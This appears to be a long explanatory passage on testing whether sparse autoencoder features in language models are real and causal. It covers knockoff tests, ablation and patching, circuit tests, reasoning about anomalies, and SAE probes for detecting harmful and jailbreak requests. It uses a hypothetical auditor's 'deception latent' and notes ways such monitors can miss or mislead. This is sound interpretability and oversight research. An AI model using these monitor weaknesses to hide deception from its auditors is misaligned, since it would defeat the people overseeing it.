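The Monte Carlo test is awkward for judging latents one by one. Testing 512 latents for a link with some label requires a correction for multiple comparisons, as the salmon's brain scan did. Dividing the 5 percent level by 512 would be enough, but reaching a p-value that small would take at least 10,239 null models. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of a method's selected findings that are false.

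Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics. The researcher gives every latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that meets two conditions:

1. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Once the latents are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the label.

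A single regression then predicts the label from the latents and knockoffs together. For latent j, let

Wⱼ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent tells us nothing about the label beyond what the other latents do, the regression has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method selects every latent with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

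(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative and the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The rule implies that at most 11 latents had a value of −0.158 or lower.

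The guarantee requires the researcher to know how the latents are distributed, though not how the label depends on them. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents were Gaussian, but SAE latents clearly aren't. One of the selected latents was zero on 95 percent of the inputs. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so it is easy to distinguish from the original. The first condition therefore fails, and the true false discovery rate could be higher than 10 percent. Knockoffs that reproduced the latents' many zeros would be safer.

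Even if the conditions held, the 10 percent would be an average over many repetitions. Enkhbayar's paper wrongly suggests that it is a limit on the errors among these 129 latents. The paper also concludes that the other 75 percent of the latents carry no signal about sentiment. This doesn't follow, because the test may have missed weak effects, and two latents that respond to the same words of praise can hide each other's contribution. A rejected latent may also represent something unrelated to sentiment, so rejection doesn't make it spurious in general.

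The knockoff test doesn't replace a comparison with random networks, because a latent can pass it without depending on training. For example, a random network's latent for the word "terrible" could pass because it is associated with negative reviews, although the network learned nothing about sentiment. Running the knockoff test on both trained and random networks would show how many of the selected latents depend on training. Even a latent that passes both tests may have no effect on the output when researchers switch it off.

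## Testing features by changing them

If a latent represents deception and the network uses it, changing the latent should change what the network does. Researchers test this in three ways, and a latent can pass one test but fail another. Ablation sets the latent's strength to zero or to its average, which should make a deceptive answer less likely. Patching replaces the latent's strength with its value on another input, so a value copied from an honest text should move the answer towards the honest one. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, which should make an otherwise honest answer deceptive.

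### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE rebuilds an activation h (the x of earlier formulas) as b + Dz and leaves an error e, so h = b + Dz + e. Suppose a researcher changes the latents' strengths from z to z′. The obvious way to insert the change is to replace h with b + Dz′, but this also deletes e. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

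If z′ equals z, the activation stays exactly as it was.

Suppose the network's log-odds for a deceptive answer are 3.0. They fall to 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and to 2.0 when the researcher also switches off the latent. A researcher who compared 3.0 with 2.0 would attribute a drop of 1.0 to the latent, although 0.8 of it came from deleting the error. If the output responds linearly, the error-preserving edit gives the correct drop of 0.2.

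This edit can also understate an effect. If the SAE missed part of the deception direction, that part stays in e, where the network can still use it. The edit may also create an activation that no real text would produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest comparing the edit with random edits of the same length, setting the latent to strengths it takes on real inputs, and measuring behaviours that should not change.

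### Latents that predict a concept without affecting it

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how often a label chosen from the inputs that activate a latent holds up when the latent is ablated. It used TopK SAEs at two layers in each of two Pythia models. Each latent's "concept" was the next token most over-represented where the latent was active. A latent passed if its enrichment, the ratio of that token's frequency there to its usual frequency, exceeded 4.

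All 16 null features failed, including random directions and latents with scrambled or noisy directions. The test was easy because none of them scored above 1.2. Even the noisy copies had lost nearly all the enrichment of the original latents, which scored at least 137.

The researchers then subtracted each enriched latent's contribution and compared the damage to predictions of its concept with the damage elsewhere:

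S = (increase in loss on the concept − increase in loss elsewhere) ÷ standard error of the difference

Ablation counted as supporting a latent if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on the concept rose. Of the 600 selected latents, 405 had enough test examples and a suitable control. Ablation supported 45 percent of these, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents that had similar activity but different concepts.

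The gap shows that enrichment is informative about a latent's effects. The 55 percent that failed are harder to interpret, because the test may have missed real effects. To check this, the researchers ablated directions that should strongly affect the concept's token. The test detected 90 percent of them in the smaller model. In the larger one, the ablation often damaged the concept less than everything else (19 percent of the time at one layer and 93 percent at the other), so a latent's failure there is little evidence that it has no effect on the concept. A second test, which had no matched controls, switched latents on where they were normally inactive. It supported 65 percent of them, and 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers revised their procedure after a first run, in which 46 percent of enriched latents and 7 percent of controls passed.

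Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observation alone can't establish how changing a feature will affect the output. Suppose every natural activation has the form (t, 0) and the output is t. The output might equal the first coordinate, or the first coordinate plus five times the second. Both rules fit every observation, but if a researcher adds 1 to the second coordinate, the output stays the same under the first rule and rises by 5 under the second. Guo and colleagues prove that this ambiguity affects any edit whose average lies outside the natural variation of the activations, unless researchers can rule out some of the possible rules.

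Researchers who have the network can resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient ∇F, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate. For an edit Δ(h), the estimated effect is

α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient estimates had the right sign for 91 to 97 percent of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, while estimates from linear probes had the right sign only 17 to 35 percent of the time. The probes did worse than guessing, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for latents that are active only on earlier tokens. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an association test ranked first barely changed this probability,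 while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

A latent can point in the right direction and still fail to respond to its feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 in a well-trained SAE.

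One cause is a pair of features that share a dimension in opposite directions, as in the earlier example x = a₁ − a₂. A latent that points along feature 1 has a cosine of −1 with feature 2, which looks like a perfect match if the sign is ignored. The latent is inactive when only feature 2 is present, so ablating it does nothing, yet steering backwards along it produces feature 2. Keeping the sign would expose these false matches, but not the other cause, in which the right latent is inactive because K other latents have higher activations. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven met the recovery standard, and one of those was inert, so it remains uncertain how often the problem occurs in real models.

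Researchers can also refute a latent's description by changing the input. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined latents that are more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90 percent of them. For the remaining latents, a language model found non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. "Responds to reasoning" is therefore a poor description of these latents. The network might still use them when it reasons, although steering them changed benchmark performance little in a small study.

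### Patches that create their own route

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a toy network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number, h₁, has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but could affect the output if it changed. The third, h₃, determines the output.

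Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The third number, which normally carries x to the output, has not changed. Instead, the patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first number, which the output ignores, to change the second, which is normally dormant. This makes it look as if the network stores x along v.

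Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, and it should finish the sentence with "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which all components add their output. Patching either direction was supposed to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Figures above 100 percent mean the preference reversed on average.

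| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP layer as a whole does not help switch the answer, and removing the disconnected part of the learned direction, which the layer's output weights map to zero, eliminates most of the direction's effect. Those weights map at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so many such directions can exist. Removing the disconnected part of the direction in the residual stream makes little difference, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

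*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the claim that the first result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the coordinates of h makes v the direction that carries the signal, but reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components.

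Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing any learned patch with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the whole activation raises the output by 4. Patching only v or only the third number also raises it by 4, while patching only the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers it by 4.

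Distributed alignment search, the method that found the GPT-2 directions, trains a patch by its effect on the output. When the training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, the patch can overshoot. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the patch to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and this removed most of the excess just before the output in 14 models. A larger effect is not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept, but an excess does not prove that the direction is illusory, since even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has one (141 percent against 124).

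### When an intervention does nothing

If switching off the deception latent doesn't change the network's answers, this may refute the claim that the network uses the feature, but it doesn't refute the assumptions of linearity and sparsity. A feature can be a single direction, and one of only a few active on an input, without affecting the output.

The network may also use the feature even though changing it had no effect. In the earlier toy network that outputs 1 if either A or B is 1, switching off A alone has no effect because B carries the same information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that in language models, knocking out one attention layer led another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with the result of ablating it. If an attention head directly adds 0.5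 to the correct answer's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this does not require a backup that switches on. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then varied the difference in these core neurons between true and false statements. On their scale λ, 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference, and −1 gives each neuron its value from the opposite statement. They fitted a line to the contribution of each later unit:

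E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight: it lowers the correct answer's score more as the core signal gets stronger. Suppose a core neuron adds 5λ to the score and a later counterweight adds −2λ. Normally λ is 1, so the total is 3. Removing the core signal takes both contributions to zero, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The drop is smaller because the counterweight has stopped lowering the score, though it can look as if the counterweight compensated for the lost signal.

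Of 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate settings that the researchers had not fitted them to (R squared of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), which suggests a gradual response instead of a sudden switch. The proportions may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In the example, the drop of 3 measures how much the network's answer depends on the neuron overall, but understates the 5 that the neuron itself contributes.

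An auditor who gets a null result has several explanations to check.

| Why switching off a latent might change nothing | What to try |
|---|---|
| Another pathway carries the same information | Ablate both pathways together |
| Counterweights cancel much of the effect | Vary the size of the edit and measure later components separately |
| Other latents or the reconstruction error contain part of the feature | Remove a probe's direction from the whole activation |
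| The latent is inactive on these inputs | Check its activity first, then steer with it |
| The test is too weak | Ablate a direction already known to affect the behaviour |
| The network does not use the feature for this task | This becomes likelier if none of the other checks restores an effect |

An intervention can also change more than the intended concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on two models' activations for them. Most latents tracked no more than one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over many latents. Yet steering with one latent generally changed several concepts, even when the concepts had been uncorrelated in the training data.

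Mueller and colleagues also found that the latents affected separate subspaces, so this separation does not guarantee that researchers can change one concept alone. The result is compatible with linear storage, because later layers can combine directions that are separate in an earlier one. An auditor who switches off a latent that detects only deception may therefore change other behaviour too.

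### Testing whole circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to perform a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests of whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one. The paper applies them to two circuits that programmers had built into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks. Those four continue repeated sequences (induction), predict variable names in Python documentation (docstring), choose between names such as Mary and John, and complete a date with a later year.

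| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full network about as often as the full network beats it | Both built-in circuits |
| Independence | Leave a remainder whose scores are unrelated to the full network's | Both built-in circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Have no connection that matters as little as one on a random added path | Both built-in circuits, induction, docstring |

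The circuits for names and dates failed all three tests, but both reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the full network. They fell well short of minimality, since the researchers could remove about half of the date circuit's connections and a fifth of the name circuit's with little loss.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the hypothesis that it meets the ideal, and this is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit. The results also depend on the type of ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, knocking out the entire network did less damage on the name and date tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not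 happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

Asiaee's confidence intervals, which allow researchers to stop a test early, hold at every sample size at once, with a probability of at most δ that the true average ever falls outside them. One version works like a series of bets against each candidate average m:

K(m) = [1 + s₁(Y₁ − m)] × [1 + s₂(Y₂ − m)] × …

Here Yₜ is the score of intervention t, between 0 and 1, and the stake sₜ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, then the bets are fair and the probability that the capital K(m) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The interval excludes any m whose capital reaches 1/δ.

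With this method, Asiaee needed 102 runs to certify that a 13-head circuit for the name task recovers at least 90 percent of normal behaviour on average. A simpler interval that is also valid at every sample size needed 1,875. A circuit with high recovery can still fail the minimality test, because it may include needless connections. Asiaee caps each recovery score at 100 percent, so a patch that overshoots would get a perfect score.

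The result can depend heavily on the chosen interventions. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each retained hidden unit had a 10 percent chance of receiving its value from another image. At a 50 percent chance, agreement fell to 69 percent.

### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a rubric that grades the evidence for each claim separately.

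| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits the latent | A label based on selected examples that activate it | The description predicts activity on new examples, with and without the concept | It also survives near-misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Predictions are well calibrated and work on new kinds of data, with equal supervision for the baseline and checks for confounding and leaks |
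| The latent is part of a mechanism | Latents that are active together, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers also vary the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error and test other pathways |
| The latent can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with checks on other abilities | Fair comparisons with other methods, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

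Patching the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layer had the predicted effect, which is moderate evidence for a mechanism. The researchers found reason to doubt the claim only when they checked for another pathway, as required in the last column. There could likewise be strong evidence that a deception latent predicts deception but weak evidence that it is part of a mechanism. That might justify using the latent in a monitor that only reads its activity, but not relying on its removal to prevent deception.

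## Which anomalies count as evidence against an assumption

Suppose an auditor expects an SAE's deception latent to activate on a batch of forged invoices, but it stays inactive. Something the auditor believed must be wrong, but the result doesn't show what. The network may not represent deception as a single direction, the SAE's L0 may be too low, its training text may have contained no invoices, or the test documents may be mislabelled.

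In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1906) argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. For an SAE, the reasoning runs as follows:

- If the assumption, the training method, the settings, the data and the metric are all sound, we should observe R.
- We do not observe R.
- Therefore at least one of the five is unsound.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener, who set out to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The claim implied a pattern of light and dark bands, and none appeared. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré in effect blamed the metric, pointing out that Neumann's claim could still be true if brightness depended on their potential energy instead.

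Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without taking the body apart, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. Interpretability researchers are somewhere in between, because they can replace the training method, settings, data and metric one at a time but can't inspect the assumption separately from the network.

How much blame each part deserves depends on how much we trusted it beforehand. In an invented example, an auditor is 90 percent sure that deception is a single direction and 60 percent sure that the L0 is suitable. The two are independent, and the prediction fails exactly when at least one is wrong, so the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. After a failure, the probability that deception is not a single direction rises from 10 percent to 0.10/0.46, or 22 percent, while the probability that the L0 is unsuitable rises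 from 40 to 87 percent. If separate checks had already made the auditor 95 percent sure of the L0, the same failure would have raised the probability that deception is not a single direction to 69 percent, so checking the settings is part of testing the assumption.

### Finding the culprit

A researcher who finds an anomaly can work through the rival causes in order of cost.

1. Rerun the method with other random seeds and more data. An anomaly that shrinks as the data grow is probably estimation error. One that persists may still come from a setting that all the runs share.
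2. Vary the settings, such as the L0, the dictionary size, the encoder and the training text.
3. Try the metric on a case with a known answer.
4. Simulate data in which the assumption holds, run the whole method on them many times, and count how often the anomaly appears.
5. Do the same with data in which the assumption fails in a specified way.

The last two steps give two rates, and the evidence depends on their ratio:

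odds that the assumption is false, after the anomaly = odds before × P(anomaly if false) / P(anomaly if true)

The next table applies this rule to two anomalies. The numbers are again invented, and both columns start from even odds.

| | Anomaly X | Anomaly Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the assumption is false | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability if the assumption is true | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.06 | 6 |
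| Probability that the assumption is false, after the anomaly appears | 51% | 86% |
| Probability that the assumption is false, after it fails to appear | 33% | 31% |

Anomaly X is almost no evidence against the assumption, because it is nearly as common when the assumption holds as when it fails. It accompanies almost every failure, so its absence would be informative, but it is rarely absent. Anomaly Y is absent from 40 percent of failures, but it is much better evidence when it appears, because it is much less common when the assumption holds.

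Several weak anomalies together are still weak evidence. Five independent anomalies like X would raise a 50 percent probability only to 57 percent, and real anomalies are rarely independent. For example, an L0 that is too low can leave latents inactive, split broad latents and mix unrelated features at the same time, so these should count as one piece of evidence.

The rates are also uncertain. If anomaly Y appeared in 2 of 20 simulations where the assumption held, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 32 percent, which would lower the 86 percent to about 65. Unrealistic simulations are a larger worry. Simulated features that are all equally common and unrelated will produce fewer anomalies than real features that satisfy the same assumption, so any anomaly in a real network will seem like stronger evidence against the assumption than it is.

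Simulating the case where the assumption is false also requires choosing a specific alternative, such as features that form circles. Another alternative might produce the anomaly at a different rate. Duhem made the related point that an experiment refuting one theory does not prove its rival, because both could be false. Physicists once thought that light had to be either a stream of particles or a wave in an ether, but James Clerk Maxwell showed that it could be an electrical disturbance. Similarly, evidence that features are not single directions is not yet evidence that they form circles.

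The following table applies the procedure to the main anomalies.

| Anomaly | Assumption in question | Rival causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an SAE's error stays nonlinear as the dictionary grows | Linearity | Weak encoder; too few active latents; missing features with overlapping directions | Replace the encoder with a search, raise the L0, and measure the same error on simulated linear features |
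| Many latents point within one plane | Each feature is a single direction | Superposition of unrelated features | Check whether in-between inputs fall between the latents, then move the activation around the shape and watch the output |
| No L0 stands out as best | Sparsity | Different latents need different settings; too narrow a range of L0 | Repeat the sweep on simulated sparse features and on random vectors with the same covariance |
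| A latent is inactive on clear examples of its concept | Monosemanticity | Absorption; too low an L0; too broad a description | Ablate the latents that are active instead, and retrain with a higher L0 |
| A broad latent breaks into narrow ones in a larger SAE | Atomicity | Too tight a limit on active latents | Raise the limit along with the dictionary size |
| SAEs with different seeds disagree | A recoverable dictionary | Too little data on rare features; more latents than features | Compare common latents separately, add data, and measure agreement on simulated features |
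| Probes on latents do worse than ordinary linear probes | Completeness | A concept that combines many features; unsuitable training text; accidental correlations | Probe the reconstruction, retrain on relevant text, and remove irrelevant latents |
| A random network scores as well as a trained one | The score reflects what the network learned | A score that misses the difference; structure already in the text | Add a second measure, such as entropy, and plant a known structure |

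### When several explanations fit perfectly

Two explanations can disagree because the same evidence supports both, though their disagreement can look like evidence that neither is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this contrastive underdetermination and separates it from holist underdetermination, its name for Duhem's problem. In interpretability, the contrastive kind is non-identifiability.

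Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates without contradicting the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

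They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried two formulas and tested each match by swapping values between inputs, as in the causal abstraction experiments described earlier. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

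The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These totals count an algorithm again each time it appears in different neurons, so they exaggerate the number of different algorithms. They also leave out many larger circuits that the researchers had no time to check. These networks were tiny, but the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

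Non-identifiability can produce the high error that normally indicates misspecification. In the earlier toy network, nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One team reports a circuit with only A, another reports a circuit with only B, and both circuits match the network's output on every input. If a cautious reviewer keeps only the nodes that the two circuits share, none remain, so the combined circuit always outputs 0 and fails whenever the input is 1. The reviewer might then wrongly conclude that no small circuit explains the network.

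Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring each candidate's error separately before comparing or combining candidates. If several have almost no error, the class is adequate for the tests run so far, and researchers need harder tests, such as the interventions that distinguished the toy network's circuits. If new interventions rule out every candidate, the class is misspecified for this wider set of tests. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, training the network on more tasks also reduced the number of possible explanations, but only up to about four tasks, and many explanations remained.

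Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour or allows researchers to control it. Whether the tie matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Either one-node circuit predicts the toy network's output on ordinary inputs, but an auditor would have to remove both nodes to disable the behaviour, and neither circuit lists both.

### Whether poor results on practical tasks count against SAEs

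In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. Some requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

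The opposite happened. The ordinary probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time, even on the unfamiliar data. No single latent fit the training examples well. Probes using about 20 latents did, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues list four possible causes and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the network's concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, may lack some of them, or may have latents for accidental patterns that are just as easy to use as the relevant ones.

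The original SAEs had not seen the model's own chat responses, and further training on chat data closed about half of the gap, so the training text explains part of it. A probe that used the whole reconstruction lost only about 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 after the extra training. The SAE had therefore discarded useful information that a better choice of latents could not have recovered, which is evidence against completeness. However, the near-perfect linear probe in the same experiment supports the assumption that harmful intent is linearly readable.

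*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes had an advantage across 113 classification datasets. The tests included conditions in which a dictionary of concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Where the validation data were trustworthy, the study used whichever method did best in validation, and adding SAE probes to the five standard methods did not improve the results. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

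Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure, in a latent that seemed to represent "living room". It identified English sentences containing the phrase with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. They first suspected accidental correlations, but removing irrelevant latents from the probe recovered only a small part of the loss. They then translated the phrase itself, and the latent did not activate on the French version at all. This refutes the claim that the latent represents the concept regardless of language, but it does not refute linearity or sparsity, since the network may well have another direction for the general concept.

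The broader result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how often it would occur if the assumptions were true. An ordinary probe can combine every direction in the activation, so with enough examples, a perfect dictionary may not improve it. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that the network's true features might help only slightly, and Smith and colleagues became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better on unfamiliar data. If they are right, poor probing results resemble anomaly X. A useful next experiment would take a network whose true features researchers know and compare ordinary probes with probes on those features.

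Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs should do better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They expect SAEs to underperform other methods when the researcher has already chosen the concept, as in detecting harmful intent, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. In a study where researchers didn't know in advance what makes people click on news headlines, an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods. A faulty latent also does less harm in this kind of study, because researchers can check the suggested concept directly in the text and then ignore the latent.

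This defence would not help the auditor with the deception latent, because deception is a concept chosen in advance and the auditor relies on the latent itself to detect it.

### When the metric is at fault

A poor score may also come from a flaw in the benchmark. Chanin's tests of SAEBench showed that one score ranks a perfect SAE below some trained ones. Chanin found a similar problem with targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether deleting the latents linked to one category harms a probe for that category more than probes for related ones. On simulated data, the standard version of this score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the latents matched the true features. For features too rare for the SAE to learn, where there should have been no relationship, the correlation was 0.42.

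A test's settings can reverse the meaning of its score. The correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and the true quality of the SAEs was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. A researcher who deleted 500 would tend to reject the better SAEs.

Random variation is a separate problem. The thresholds mentioned earlier for a reliable difference between two scores come from Chanin's five evaluations of one SAE:

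smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation of the five scores

For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted latents, this threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. For probing with one latent, the threshold fell from 0.035 to 0.004 in a version with more careful fitting and 113 datasets instead of five.

Results also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. One surprising result from such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence about whether an assumption holds or a new design is better.

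But noise is not a reason to dismiss every negative result about SAEs. The 113 datasets in the most reliable probing benchmark come from Kantamneni and colleagues, so this audit gives little reason to dismiss theirs. The audit's simulated features are sparse and linear by design, so they show only how a metric behaves when those assumptions hold. The odds calculation also needs the rate when the assumptions fail, and nobody has shown in the same way how a metric behaves then.

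Weak baselines can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making SAEs look useful. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using latents from the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results that disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline.

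### Repairs that make new predictions

Defenders of an assumption can always blame another part of the bundle, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell such repairs from excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that rival theories do not and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing.

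Several repairs to SAE research look different by this standard.

| Repair | What it predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE had too little chat data | Training on chats should improve the detection of harmful requests | About half of the gap closed |
| Broad latents split because too few latents may be active | Raising the limit should restore the broad latents | It did in embedding models; a similar test in Gemma would be the next step |
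| SAEs suit discovery better than detection | SAEs should beat strong baselines at finding unknown concepts | Mixed |
| The dictionary is still too small | Nothing, unless someone states how large it must be and what will improve | None possible |

The discovery defence began by sorting existing results, which is easy to do after the event, but it also makes a prediction that the headline study supports. The evidence is less favourable for another discovery task, finding faults in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation latent separated human from AI-written text, which led them to an accidental difference in how the texts ended. They could have found the same difference by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at what activated it most. Smith and colleagues used latents to find that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they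 doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. A fair test would use latents and probes to look for the same undiscovered faults, with the same effort spent on each method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, express a similar standard in a formula. They score an explanation E by

log P(data given E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small change raises the score. Suppose, with both terms in bits, that a special exception for French improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe. The score falls by 7, so the exception isn't worth adding. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and a good score on old data is still weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new data. They count success on new data as a separate virtue, which they call fruitfulness.

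Lakatos allowed researchers to keep working on a programme with unexplained anomalies, since every theory has some and a degenerating programme can recover. He set no deadline for abandoning a programme. The DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from basic SAE research without waiting to learn which of its four explanations was correct, partly because other groups had also found few tasks where SAEs beat good baselines. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and investigating unexplained behaviour.

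## Reporting a method's limits in a safety case

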